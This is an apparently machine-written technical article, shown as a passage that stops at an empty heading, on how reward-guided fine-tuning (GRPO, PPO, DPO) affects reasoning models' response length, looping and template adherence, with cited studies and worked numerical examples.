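# Response length, repetition and template failures in reasoning models after reward-guided fine-tuning

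## What can change besides accuracy when a reasoning model is fine-tuned on rewards?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before its final answer. Developers often train such a model further through reward-guided fine-tuning, which uses a score or a preference to decide which sample responses to make more likely. The usual aim is a larger share of correct answers, and the gains can be big. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this method to raise the score of a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

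Over the same run, the model's responses grew steadily longer. Besides accuracy and length, fine-tuning on rewards can change how much a model repeats itself and whether it keeps to the output format that its users' software requires.

### Tokens, traces and templates

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It stops when it produces a special end token or reaches the token limit, which the operator sets. A response that reaches the limit before it is finished is cut off, or truncated.

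Guo and colleagues first allowed DeepSeek-R1-Zero 32,768 tokens per response, then doubled the limit to 65,536 after about 8,200 training steps. Accuracy and response length both jumped then, which suggests that the old limit had been too low for some responses.

A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its answer. A template fixes where the trace and the answer go. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero template, the trace goes between "think" tags and the answer follows between "answer" tags. Prompts for mathematics often ask for the final result inside a box, a typesetting command that a program can find easily. For instance, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) took the contents of the last box as the model's answer in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*. A program that grades only the boxed answer has nothing to grade if the response has no box.

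### Three ways to train on a reward

Here x is a question, y is a response, r is the reward for y, and π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole of y given x.

Reward-weighted fine-tuning is the closest of the three families to ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. Each example now counts in proportion to its reward, so training maximizes the average of

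r · log π(y | x)

Reward-weighted fine-tuning weights each response by its reward, so a response with reward 2 counts twice as much as one with reward 1, and a response with reward 0 has no effect. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, used this method to teach models to ask clarifying questions. They trained on a fixed set of scored conversations, without sampling new ones. They also proved that, if rewards are never negative, this objective plus a constant is a lower bound on the model's expected reward. The bound is exact only while the model matches the one that generated the data, and they expect it to be loose in practice. In a second version, they subtracted an average from each reward and divided by the spread. This gave poor responses a negative weight, so training made them less likely.

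The second family works from pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, needs a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same question. With π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model, training increases

log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to increase the probability of a chosen response relative to that of a rejected one, measured from their values before training. For a mathematics problem, the pair might be one correct and one incorrect solution. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on human preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it, but DPO skips both steps.

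In reinforcement learning, the third family, the model writes fresh responses throughout training and something scores them. That may be a checker, meaning a program that compares the answer with a reference or runs the model's code against tests. It may also be a reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best-known method for reasoning models. It samples a group of responses to one question, sixteen in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and gives response i the advantage

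Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four of the sixteen responses are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the tokens of the right responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard GRPO loss also divides by the length of each response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the growth in the length of wrong answers to this division.

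In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) showed that when the reward is simply right or wrong, and every token in a response shares the same advantage, GRPO reduces to weighted supervised learning on right and wrong responses. The derivation drops GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model and assumes that updates stay small enough not to trigger GRPO's clipping rule. Their supervised version performed about as well as GRPO on two sets of arithmetic problems. Side effects can arise because all three families of methods typically judge a response as a whole. If a correct solution contains five needless checks, training reinforces the checks along with the step that solved the problem.

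A reward can cover more than correctness. Guo and colleagues added a format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer in a box, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for no box, so it penalizes a missing box more than a wrong answer. A rising reward also doesn't guarantee rising accuracy. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

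### The three side effects

**Verbosity imbalance** means that responses are longer in some cases than in others without a good reason. In one of the term's two senses, it refers to a difference between correct and incorrect responses, measured by the length gap, which is the mean length of incorrect responses minus the mean length of correct ones. Fine-tuning could widen this gap while barely changing the overall average if correct responses got shorter and incorrect ones got longer.

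Fine-tuning may also change response length differently across tasks, making a model brief on school arithmetic and long-winded on programming, or the reverse. Some of this is sensible, since hard problems need more working. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 spends fewer tokens on simple tasks, though it still overthinks some simple questions. The length of the required answer does not fully explain these differences. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open models short programs and asked either for the output of a given input or for an input that would produce a given output. Both tasks require short answers, but most of the models rarely ran out of tokens on the first, while several often did on the second.

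**Token repetition** can be harmless, as when a model restates a check it has already made. It can also ruin a response when the model enters a loop, repeating the same text or step without making progress. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a response that went from mild repetition to a loop. A small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, had to pair twelve letters into two-letter words and work out a probability. It counted the pairings correctly, then repeatedly derived the fact that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated one statement about this without end.

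Researchers define looping differently. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any sequence of 30 units of text appears in it at least 20 times. Twist and colleagues look for a repeating pattern at the end of the trace that covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. Both tests depend on repeated wording, so they can miss a model that repeats the same argument in new words each time.

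**Template non-adherence** covers parts of the layout that are missing (a response with no box), empty (a pair of think tags with nothing between them), misplaced, or unfinished (a trace that opens and never closes). A model can also learn to leave the think tags empty from supervised fine-tuning, so the software that accompanies *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) can leave the reasoning block out of the training signal. Koh and colleagues observed misplaced parts when they inserted the closing think tag partway through a trace to make the model answer early. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, then continued reasoning where the answer should have been and closed its trace a second time in 23 or 34 percent of responses, depending on the rule for choosing the stopping point.

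Template adherence is the share of responses that contain every required part, in order and with none left empty. Checks vary in strictness. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses a demanding check that requires a response to contain exactly one closing think tag, include real reasoning if the model classifies the question as answerable, and end with an answer of some minimum length.

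An invented response shows all three faults. The question is "What is 17 × 6?", the template requires reasoning between think tags followed by a boxed answer, and the token limit is 150.

| Stage | What the model writes | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| After the opening think tag | 17 × 6 is 10 × 6 plus 7 × 6. That is 60 + 42 = 102. | None. Closing the trace and boxing 102 here would bring the total to about 40 tokens. |
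| Next | Let me check. 6 × 17 is 60 + 42, so 102. | Mild token repetition: a restated check. |
| Next | Wait, let me check again. 60 + 42 = 102. Wait, let me check again. 60 + 42 = 102. (And so on, six times in all.) | Severe token repetition: a loop. |
| At token 150 | Wait, let me | Template non-adherence: the trace is unfinished and the box is missing. |
| Whole response | 150 tokens | Verbosity imbalance: this response, which scores as wrong, is almost four times as long as a correct one to the same question. |

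### From a loop to a missing answer

The model in the example gets no credit, even though its first line contains the right number. Because it loops, its response grows until it reaches the token limit and is cut off inside the trace, before the model has written its answer field. The checker finds no answer and scores the response as wrong. During training, the penalty can be worse than zero. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large open reinforcement learning system, reports that the default is to punish truncated responses, even those whose reasoning was sound.

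Twist and colleagues gave each model about 32,000 tokens per programming task and counted the responses that used all of them without closing the reasoning trace. For several combinations of model and task, more than half of the responses failed this way. Overall, 94 percent of these failures contained a loop, and the lowest share for any model was 62 percent, for OLMo3-7B. Length alone is a poor sign of trouble, though, because 99 percent of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer contained no loop. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) also reports that, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, a small share of traces never closed, mainly because of repetition.

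None of this proves that looping prevented the models from answering correctly. A model may loop because the problem is too hard for it, in which case it would have failed anyway. Twist and colleagues have evidence on both sides. When they forced the closing tag after a moderate number of tokens, the accuracy of CodeReason-7B, a programming model, rose by almost 20 percentage points, so it could have solved at least some of the problems it had failed. They picked the best token limit after seeing the results, however, which inflates the gain. But a prompt that discouraged step-by-step reasoning cut the share of truncated answers from Qwen3-8B from 21.4 to 3.6 percent and left accuracy about the same.

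These measurements also come from finished models, so they cannot show what reward-guided fine-tuning added. Other kinds of training produce the same faults. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned by imitating responses from QwQ-32B, and Pipis and colleagues found that it looped in 30 percent of its responses when it always took the most probable next token, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that science and mathematics scores rose when more long reasoning traces were added to the supervised data, but so did excessive reflection and backtracking. Format failures can also appear before any reward training. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B at that stage, and it averaged 38.2 percent over five mathematics benchmarks with no template and 0.0 percent with the DeepSeek-R1 template. Attributing a side effect to fine-tuning therefore requires testing the starting model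 too, with the same template, token limit and sampling settings.

Accuracy alone doesn't show these changes, because a reasoning mistake, a loop that hits the length limit and a correct result in the wrong place all score zero. Accuracy can rise because a model solves more problems or only because it finishes more of its responses. It can also stay level while correct responses get shorter and wrong ones continue until they hit the length limit.

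A model's score can depend as much on how a program reads its responses as on the model's ability. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning for models that take in images, Kimi-VL omitted a required field from 602 replies. It scored 33.1 on one part of the test under a lenient reading rule, but the same replies would have scored 6.5 without that rule. The benchmark also scores truncated responses as unanswered, and its ranking excludes any result in which truncation or an overfull context affected more than 15 percent of the responses.

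## Why are wrong answers often longer than right ones?

Reasoning models usually write more when they get a question wrong than when they get it right. Four causes could produce this pattern even if the training objective has no fault. Hard problems lead to both longer working and more errors. A model that has not reached an answer keeps writing. Graders mark responses as wrong when they are cut off at the length limit. Longer working also gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

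### Where the pattern appears

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested many open models on six mathematics benchmarks. Models pick tokens partly at random, so their answers vary between runs. To account for this, the researchers ran the three smallest benchmarks ten times each and the others three times. Short responses were much more likely to be right. In nearly every model, the chance of error rose with length, most clearly beyond 10,000 tokens.

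Results on medical questions are similar. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared token counts for strong, middling and weak reasoning models in each size class. Models typically wrote more on the questions they got wrong, regardless of size or developer.

For factual questions, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *BARREL*, used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in a multiple-choice form. Wrong answers were longer for all five models, by between 33 percent (DeepSeek-R1) and 137 percent (QwQ-32B). They repeated the comparison on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and school arithmetic (GSM8K), with these average numbers of reasoning tokens:

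| Model | CommonsenseQA, right | CommonsenseQA, wrong | GSM8K, right | GSM8K, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 503 | 1,227 | 644 | 888 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 449 | 633 | 142 | 151 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 447 | 903 | 147 | 144 |
| QwQ-32B | 453 | 1,356 | 914 | 2,111 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 459 | 717 | 148 | 144 |

On arithmetic, wrong answers are much longer than right ones only for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the two models that wrote the most. The two Llama models wrote about 145 tokens whether they were right or wrong. Perhaps they did too little searching or checking on these problems to make their wrong answers longer.

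Programming is a clearer exception. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave six reasoning models 100 programming tasks and asked them to reason in numbered steps. On the 86 ordinary tasks, the number of steps had almost no relation to success. On the 14 hard ones, whether successful attempts had more or fewer steps than failed ones depended on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 13.75 steps when it succeeded and 8.10 when it failed, whereas Qwen-QwQ averaged 4.5 when it succeeded and 6.2 when it failed. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to succeed with fewer steps.

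These results for hard tasks rest on very little data, because Gemini solved four of the 14 and DeepSeek-R1 solved two. Steps are also a rough measure of length, since Gemini's averaged 44 words in successful attempts and 67 in failed ones. Multiplying steps by words per step gives roughly 610 words for a success and 540 for a failure, a much smaller difference than in the step counts. For Qwen-QwQ, the same calculation nearly eliminates the difference, giving about 190 words for a success and 185 for a failure.

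### Hard problems and pooled averages

Problem difficulty is the simplest explanation. If harder problems lead to both longer answers and more errors, wrong answers will be longer on average even if length has no effect on correctness.

In *Too long; didn't solve*, Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) found that models failed more often on mathematics problems with longer human-written solutions. They ran each of five models five times on 607 new problems, each with a solution written by an expert. The rank correlation between solution length and failure was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The problem writers tried to make the problems too hard for strong models, so few were easy, which may have weakened the correlation. Solution length also depends partly on the author's style. The study did not measure the length of the models' own responses, so it links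 failure to problems that need more work, but not to longer responses.

Difficulty can have a large effect when a researcher pools responses to different problems. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, once each. Each response takes 500 tokens if the problem is easy and 3,000 if it is hard, whether the answer is right or wrong.

| Problems | Right | Wrong | Tokens per response |
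|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 10 | 500 |
| 100 hard | 30 | 70 | 3,000 |
| Mean tokens over all 200 | 1,125 | 2,687.5 | |

The 120 right answers use 45,000 tokens on easy problems and 90,000 on hard ones, an average of 1,125 per answer. The 80 wrong answers use 5,000 and 210,000, an average of 2,687.5. Wrong answers are therefore 1,562.5 tokens longer on average, even though right and wrong answers to the same problem have the same average length. The difference arises because most right answers come from easy problems and most wrong ones come from hard problems, which get longer answers.

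Fine-tuning can widen this kind of gap without changing the length of any response. Suppose further training makes the model solve all 100 easy problems and changes nothing else. Right answers now average about 1,077 tokens and wrong ones 3,000, so the gap grows from 1,562.5 to about 1,923 tokens. Someone who looked only at the pooled averages might conclude that training had made wrong answers longer, when it had only made the model more accurate on easy problems.

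The results from mathematics, medicine and factual questions above all pool different questions, so difficulty could account for some or all of those gaps.

### The same problem, answered ten times

Comparing right and wrong responses to the same problem removes this effect, because the problem is equally hard for both. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) had a model answer 150 problems, 30 from each of five mathematics benchmarks, ten times each. They dropped the problems that the model always or never solved, since those had only right or only wrong responses. For each remaining problem, they calculated the difference between the average lengths of the right and wrong responses.

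Wrong responses were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 5,910 for its 7B version. Both models learned to reason by imitating responses from DeepSeek-R1. These differences are big compared with the 7B model's average response, which ranged from about 5,000 to 11,400 tokens on four of the five benchmarks in the main evaluation of *ShorterBetter*.

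In the pooling example, the same calculation would give zero. Difficulty therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least for these two models. Something that varies between attempts at the same problem must also contribute. For instance, the model could happen to start with an approach that is longer and less reliable.

The comparison covers only problems that a model sometimes solves, so it provides no evidence about problems the model always gets wrong. It doesn't show how much of the pooled gap comes from difficulty, because Yi and colleagues did not report a pooled figure for the same responses. They also don't mention removing truncated responses, which could account for much of the gap.

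### Searching for an answer

A model tends to stop once it has an answer that passes its checks. Otherwise, it keeps reasoning and may eventually guess. This alone can make wrong responses longer than right ones to the same problem.

Suppose each attempt at a problem takes 1,000 tokens and has a 50 percent chance of finding the right answer. After four failed attempts, the model gives up and guesses wrongly. Its right answers average about 1,733 tokens and its wrong ones 4,000. The extra length does not cause the errors. If the model gave up after two failed attempts, the gap would shrink to about 667 tokens, but accuracy would drop from 94 to 75 percent.

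Yang and colleagues sorted 150 long wrong responses by hand, 50 from each of three models. In 78 of them, the model reasoned at length without reaching a conclusion and then abruptly committed to an answer, which fits the search explanation. In 49 others, the model found the right answer and then abandoned it, which fits the idea that longer reasoning creates more chances of error. Most of the rest started from a false assumption and then wrongly confirmed it. Yang and colleagues did not sort right answers this way, so some of those may also have been late guesses that happened to be correct.

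In one experiment, models learned to consider a few candidate answers and to reply that they did not know if none had good support. Before this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 477 tokens for right answers and 826 for wrong ones. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the averages were 478 and 485. The gap almost vanished because wrong answers became shorter, which suggests that their extra length came largely from searching too long. However, the trained model also declined some questions, so its remaining wrong answers came from a different mix of questions.

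### Responses that run out of tokens

Truncation links length to error through the grading, since a response cut off before its answer counts as wrong.

Truncation could explain much of the length gap between wrong and right answers to the same problem. The evaluations in *ShorterBetter* allowed 16,000 tokens per response. A hypothetical problem might have six right responses of 5,000 tokens each and four wrong ones, two of 5,000 tokens and two cut off at the limit. The wrong responses would average 10,500 tokens, so truncation alone would produce a gap of 5,500, close to what Yi and colleagues measured.

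Researchers can test whether truncation explains the gap by looking at responses that finished well below the token limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues did so with a limit of about 32,000 tokens for most models. Responses close to the limit were almost always wrong, but even among those that finished well short of it, longer responses were wrong more often. Warner and colleagues used a similar limit, and only seven models hit it in more than 1 percent of evaluations, with MiroThinker 1.5 30B the highest at 13 percent. Average response lengths on factual questions were even further below such limits, at no more than about 1,400 tokens on CommonsenseQA. A pooled gap can therefore arise without truncation, but no comparable check exists for the same-problem gap.

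Both obvious remedies for truncation have drawbacks. Dropping truncated responses removes the longest wrong answers and no right ones, so it can hide a real difference in length. Raising the limit is better because some responses will then finish correctly and count as long right answers, but others will only get longer. *ShorterBetter* includes a response from the 1.5B model, produced under a limit of 16,000 tokens, that had broken down into a jumble of words such as "Wait" and "the", and more tokens would probably not have led to a right answer.

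### More working, more chances of error

The remaining explanation is that length itself causes errors. If every step carried an independent 1 percent risk of a fatal mistake, a 20-step solution would be right about 82 percent of the time and a 100-step solution about 37 percent. Real models can correct mistakes, so their accuracy may fall more slowly, but they can also replace a correct result with a wrong one.

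In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model reaches the right answer and then loses it. They split each trace at its line breaks and made the model answer after every piece. On the 2025 AIME contest, Qwen3 gave the right answer at some point on 91.7 percent of problems but ended with it on only 58.3 percent, so it lost the right answer on about a third. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lost the right answer on 22.1 percent.

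These figures probably overstate how often the model had really solved the problem, because asking after every line gives it many chances to guess correctly. But if luck were the main cause, lost answers should be most common on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest. In tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues found that they were more common on free-form questions (24 percent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 percent).

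Even so, a model that loses a right answer late in its working would not necessarily do better with less working. To test this, researchers have to change the length and measure accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. Average length fell from 17.2 to 8.9 steps, but accuracy also fell, from 66.5 to 64.3 percent, and the share of lost answers rose from 10.1 to 18.4 percent.

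Warner and colleagues looked at the opposite change, longer reasoning, in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Higher settings produced longer reasoning and better scores on almost every medical benchmark, but the models still wrote more on the questions they got wrong. Warner and colleagues conclude that hard or unfamiliar questions cause the extra reasoning, and that the extra reasoning does not generally cause the errors. Their result concerns averages, so some individual responses could still have gone wrong because they went on too long.

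The programming study by Xue and colleagues also shows that a correlation between length and success can be misleading. On hard tasks, Gemini's successful attempts had many more steps than its failed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But when they asked it to retry the hard tasks it had failed, using 10 to 100 percent more steps, it solved none of them. Other models sometimes succeeded on a retry, but their results did not improve steadily as the number of steps grew, and a second try can also succeed by luck. Shortening the reasoning did more harm on hard tasks, where a cut of only 10 percent made most models start to fail tasks they had previously solved.

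These experiments give little reason to think that length is the main cause of wrong answers. Long reasoning sometimes turns a correct result into a wrong one, but it also lets models solve problems they would otherwise miss.

### The gap before reinforcement learning

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the link between length and error was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained only by supervised fine-tuning. This comparison cannot establish that rewards make wrong answers longer, because many of the reinforcement-learning models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already showed the link clearly. The Qwen2.5-Math base models showed it only slightly, but their 4,096-token limit left much less room for a difference in length.

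The two models that Yi and colleagues tested had gaps of more than 5,000 tokens, though neither was itself trained with reinforcement learning. GRPO's length bias therefore cannot have affected them directly, although they may have picked up its effects by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with GRPO. A large gap in a model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning may likewise have existed before that training.

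## Can the training objective make wrong answers grow longer?

The training objective can probably make wrong answers grow longer, but it is unclear how much this adds to the length gap between wrong and correct answers that exists before training. GRPO's usual loss penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Training may therefore remove short wrong answers faster than long ones, which would make the remaining wrong answers longer on average. Experiments with small models support this, but other features of training can hide or reverse the effect.

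### How GRPO weights each token

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and then averages over the response's tokens. Leaving out the clipping rule and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training on one question maximizes

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) · Σₜ Aᵢ · π(yᵢₜ) / π_old(yᵢₜ)

Here G is the number of responses in the group, Lᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The last fraction divides the current probability of token t by its probability when the model wrote the response. At the start of an update the two are equal, so the gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the model, is

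(1/G) · Σᵢ (Aᵢ / Lᵢ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ)

Each token in response i therefore has a weight of Aᵢ / Lᵢ, apart from the factor 1/G that all responses share.

Suppose a model answers a question four times, twice correctly and twice incorrectly. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

| Response | Length in tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
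|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct | 200 | +1 | 0.005 |
| Long correct | 800 | +1 | 0.00125 |
| Short incorrect | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |
| Long incorrect | 1,600 | −1 | −0.000625 |

Each token in the long incorrect response gets a quarter of the penalty given to a token in the short incorrect one. Each token in the short correct response gets four times the reinforcement given to a token in the long correct one. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes right answers shorter and wrong answers longer. If all four responses had the same length, dividing by length would affect them equally.

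### From a weaker penalty to a longer answer

A weak penalty still makes the long incorrect response less likely. The long response's share of wrong answers grows only if the short incorrect response becomes less likely faster.

The effect is easiest to see if the first token decides which of the four responses the model writes, and each has a 25 percent chance at the start. The table shows one large update with GRPO's weights, and the same update with every response divided by 750, the group's average length. (Each update adds 100 times the token's weight to the score from which the model computes its probability.)

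| | Before | After dividing by each response's length | After dividing by 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 25% | 36.6% | 28.3% |
| Correct, 800 tokens | 25% | 25.2% | 28.3% |
| Incorrect, 400 tokens | 25% | 17.3% | 21.7% |
| Incorrect, 1,600 tokens | 25% | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| Mean length, correct | 500 | 444 | 500 |
| Mean length, incorrect | 1,000 | 1,056 | 1,000 |
| Mean length, all | 750 | 678 | 717 |

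With GRPO's weights, the length gap grows from 500 to 612 tokens, even though the average response gets shorter. With the constant divisor, the model also becomes more accurate, but the gap stays at 500.

Extending this example to a real model is an informal step, because in the example a single token decides everything and only that token's weight matters. A real response contains many choices, and its total penalty does not depend on its length, because a longer response has a smaller penalty per token but more tokens: 400 tokens at −0.0025 and 1,600 tokens at −0.000625 both add up to −1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection. The long response keeps its advantage if a few early choices determine its length, but may lose it if many small choices do. Making a token less likely also doesn't determine what replaces it, and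 the replacement could start a shorter response.

Fatemi and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the end token. If a response is wrong, lowering the probability of its end token reduces the loss, so the model becomes more likely to keep writing at that point. If the response is right, raising that probability reduces the loss. Dividing the loss by length doesn't change this, because it only affects the size of the update, not its direction.

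However, their proof holds all the earlier tokens fixed. A real update also lowers the probability of every other token in the wrong response, which raises the probability of alternatives, including stopping early. The proof identifies one effect that favors longer wrong answers but doesn't show that it outweighs the others. It also doesn't cover truncated responses, which have no end token.

### The Dr. GRPO correction

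Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected method called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides each response's summed token loss by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by the response's length, and it no longer divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

The first change follows from the usual derivation of reinforcement learning. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient of the expected reward is then the average, over sampled responses, of

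A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ)

where A is the reward minus the group's mean. Nothing in this expression divides by the number of tokens. A constant divisor only rescales the whole gradient, while a divisor that varies between responses changes their relative influence.

The second change concerns how GRPO weights questions of different difficulty. In a group of eight answers with four right, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages. With only one right or one wrong answer, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples the advantages. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

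To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model (one not yet fine-tuned), on competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, responses grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were also substantially shorter after Dr. GRPO than after GRPO. A comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave a similar result for overall length.

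This is good evidence that growth in response length does not always reflect better reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the length divisor, because Dr. GRPO removes both the length divisor and the standard deviation. Removing the standard deviation shifts training toward questions of middling difficulty, which could also affect length.

The problem also occurs in public implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. PPO's formula sums over tokens without dividing by length, but Liu and colleagues checked five public codebases that implement it for language models (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five divide by each response's length. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and averaging is harmless.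 The SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero projects had reported growing responses as a sign of emerging reasoning.

### A separate argument about PPO

Fatemi and colleagues argue that PPO can lengthen wrong answers because of how it assigns advantages. PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. A token's advantage depends on how much the prediction changes after that token, and on R, the difference between the final reward and the last prediction.

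A setting called λ, usually 0.95, makes the influence of R fade toward the start of the response. The last token receives all of R, the one before it 95 percent, and a token 100 places earlier about 0.6 percent. Over a long response these shares add up to R / (1 − λ), or 20R. If the loss averages over all T tokens, its main term is

−R / (T · (1 − λ))

For a wrong answer with R = −1, this gives a loss of 0.02 at 1,000 tokens and 0.002 at 10,000. For a right answer with R = +1, the losses are −0.02 and −0.002. Since training minimizes the loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors long wrong answers and short right ones.

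The T in this formula comes from averaging the loss over the response's tokens, which Liu and colleagues also found in the five codebases. If PPO summed over tokens instead, the main term would be −R / (1 − λ) at any length. A lower loss for longer responses doesn't guarantee that training will produce them, because the gradient changes token probabilities and treats the length of each sampled response as fixed.

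The argument also holds only if the value model is imperfect. If it predicted every failure exactly, R would be zero and the main term would vanish. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on changes to the value model prevents this by keeping its predictions closer to zero than the true reward is.

Their experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. During PPO training, the loss fell as responses grew longer. The formula gives longer responses a lower loss regardless of why they grew, so this correlation doesn't show that the loss caused the growth.

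GRPO behaved differently on the same kind of problem because its rewards provide no training signal when every response in a group is wrong. In a GRPO run on four unsolved olympiad problems, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because the penalty for drifting from the starting model was the only part of the loss still affecting training. Any length bias in GRPO must therefore come from questions that the model sometimes gets right.

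Fatemi and colleagues also tested the opposite prediction, that training on solvable problems shortens responses. They used three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 16 to 37.5 percent of the time on average. Under both PPO and GRPO, responses got shorter as accuracy rose. In another test, PPO training on eight mathematics problems cut the 1.5B model's average length over four benchmarks from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Accuracy dropped by one to three percentage points on the three mathematics benchmarks and rose on the fourth, which covers science and engineering.

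The length formula may not be the only reason for this drop. The PPO reward was −1 for a response with no boxed answer and −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer, so a model could also increase its reward by finishing before it ran out of tokens.

### Credit for text after the answer

Right answers can grow longer too, because rewarding a whole correct response also reinforces any needless checks in it. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit assignment problem.

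The reinforcement makes checking more common when right responses to a question contain more of it than wrong ones. If both contained equal amounts, the positive and negative weights would roughly cancel.

Wei and colleagues looked for this pattern while training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using rewards for correctness and format. They split each response into sentences and found the first point at which a program could extract the right answer. During training, words associated with checking became more common both before and after that point. Right responses also repeated their own final answer more often than wrong responses to the same question.

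Some of this checking may catch mistakes and make a response more likely to be right, in which case the reward is reinforcing useful behavior. Repeating an answer is also only a rough sign of waste.

GRPO has two opposing effects on the length of right answers. Dividing by length favors the shorter of two correct responses, while crediting the whole response reinforces any extra text that tends to accompany success. The balance can differ between models. Wei and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to three Qwen3 models already trained to reason, and measured the length of their reasoning on mathematics, science and programming questions. Average length fell slightly in all three, to between 91 and 98 percent of the original. These averages include wrong answers, but they show that crediting the whole response does not always make reasoning longer.

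Wei and colleagues propose dynamic rollout editing, which cuts a response shortly after the right answer first appears and has the model write a final answer from there. If that answer is still right, the edited version receives a higher score than the original. Training penalizes only the original's text after the cut, not the opening that the two versions share.

| Model | Reasoning tokens before training | After GRPO | After dynamic rollout editing |
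|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 17,407 | 16,739 | 12,545 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 | 13,365 | 10,572 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 14,572 | 13,238 | 10,979 |

Average accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points for the two smaller models and fell by 1.0 point for the largest. On a sample of AIME problems, most of the reduction in length came from text after the right answer. Much of that text was therefore unnecessary, but the GRPO runs did not cause it, because these models already wrote it before those runs began.

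### Testing the length bias

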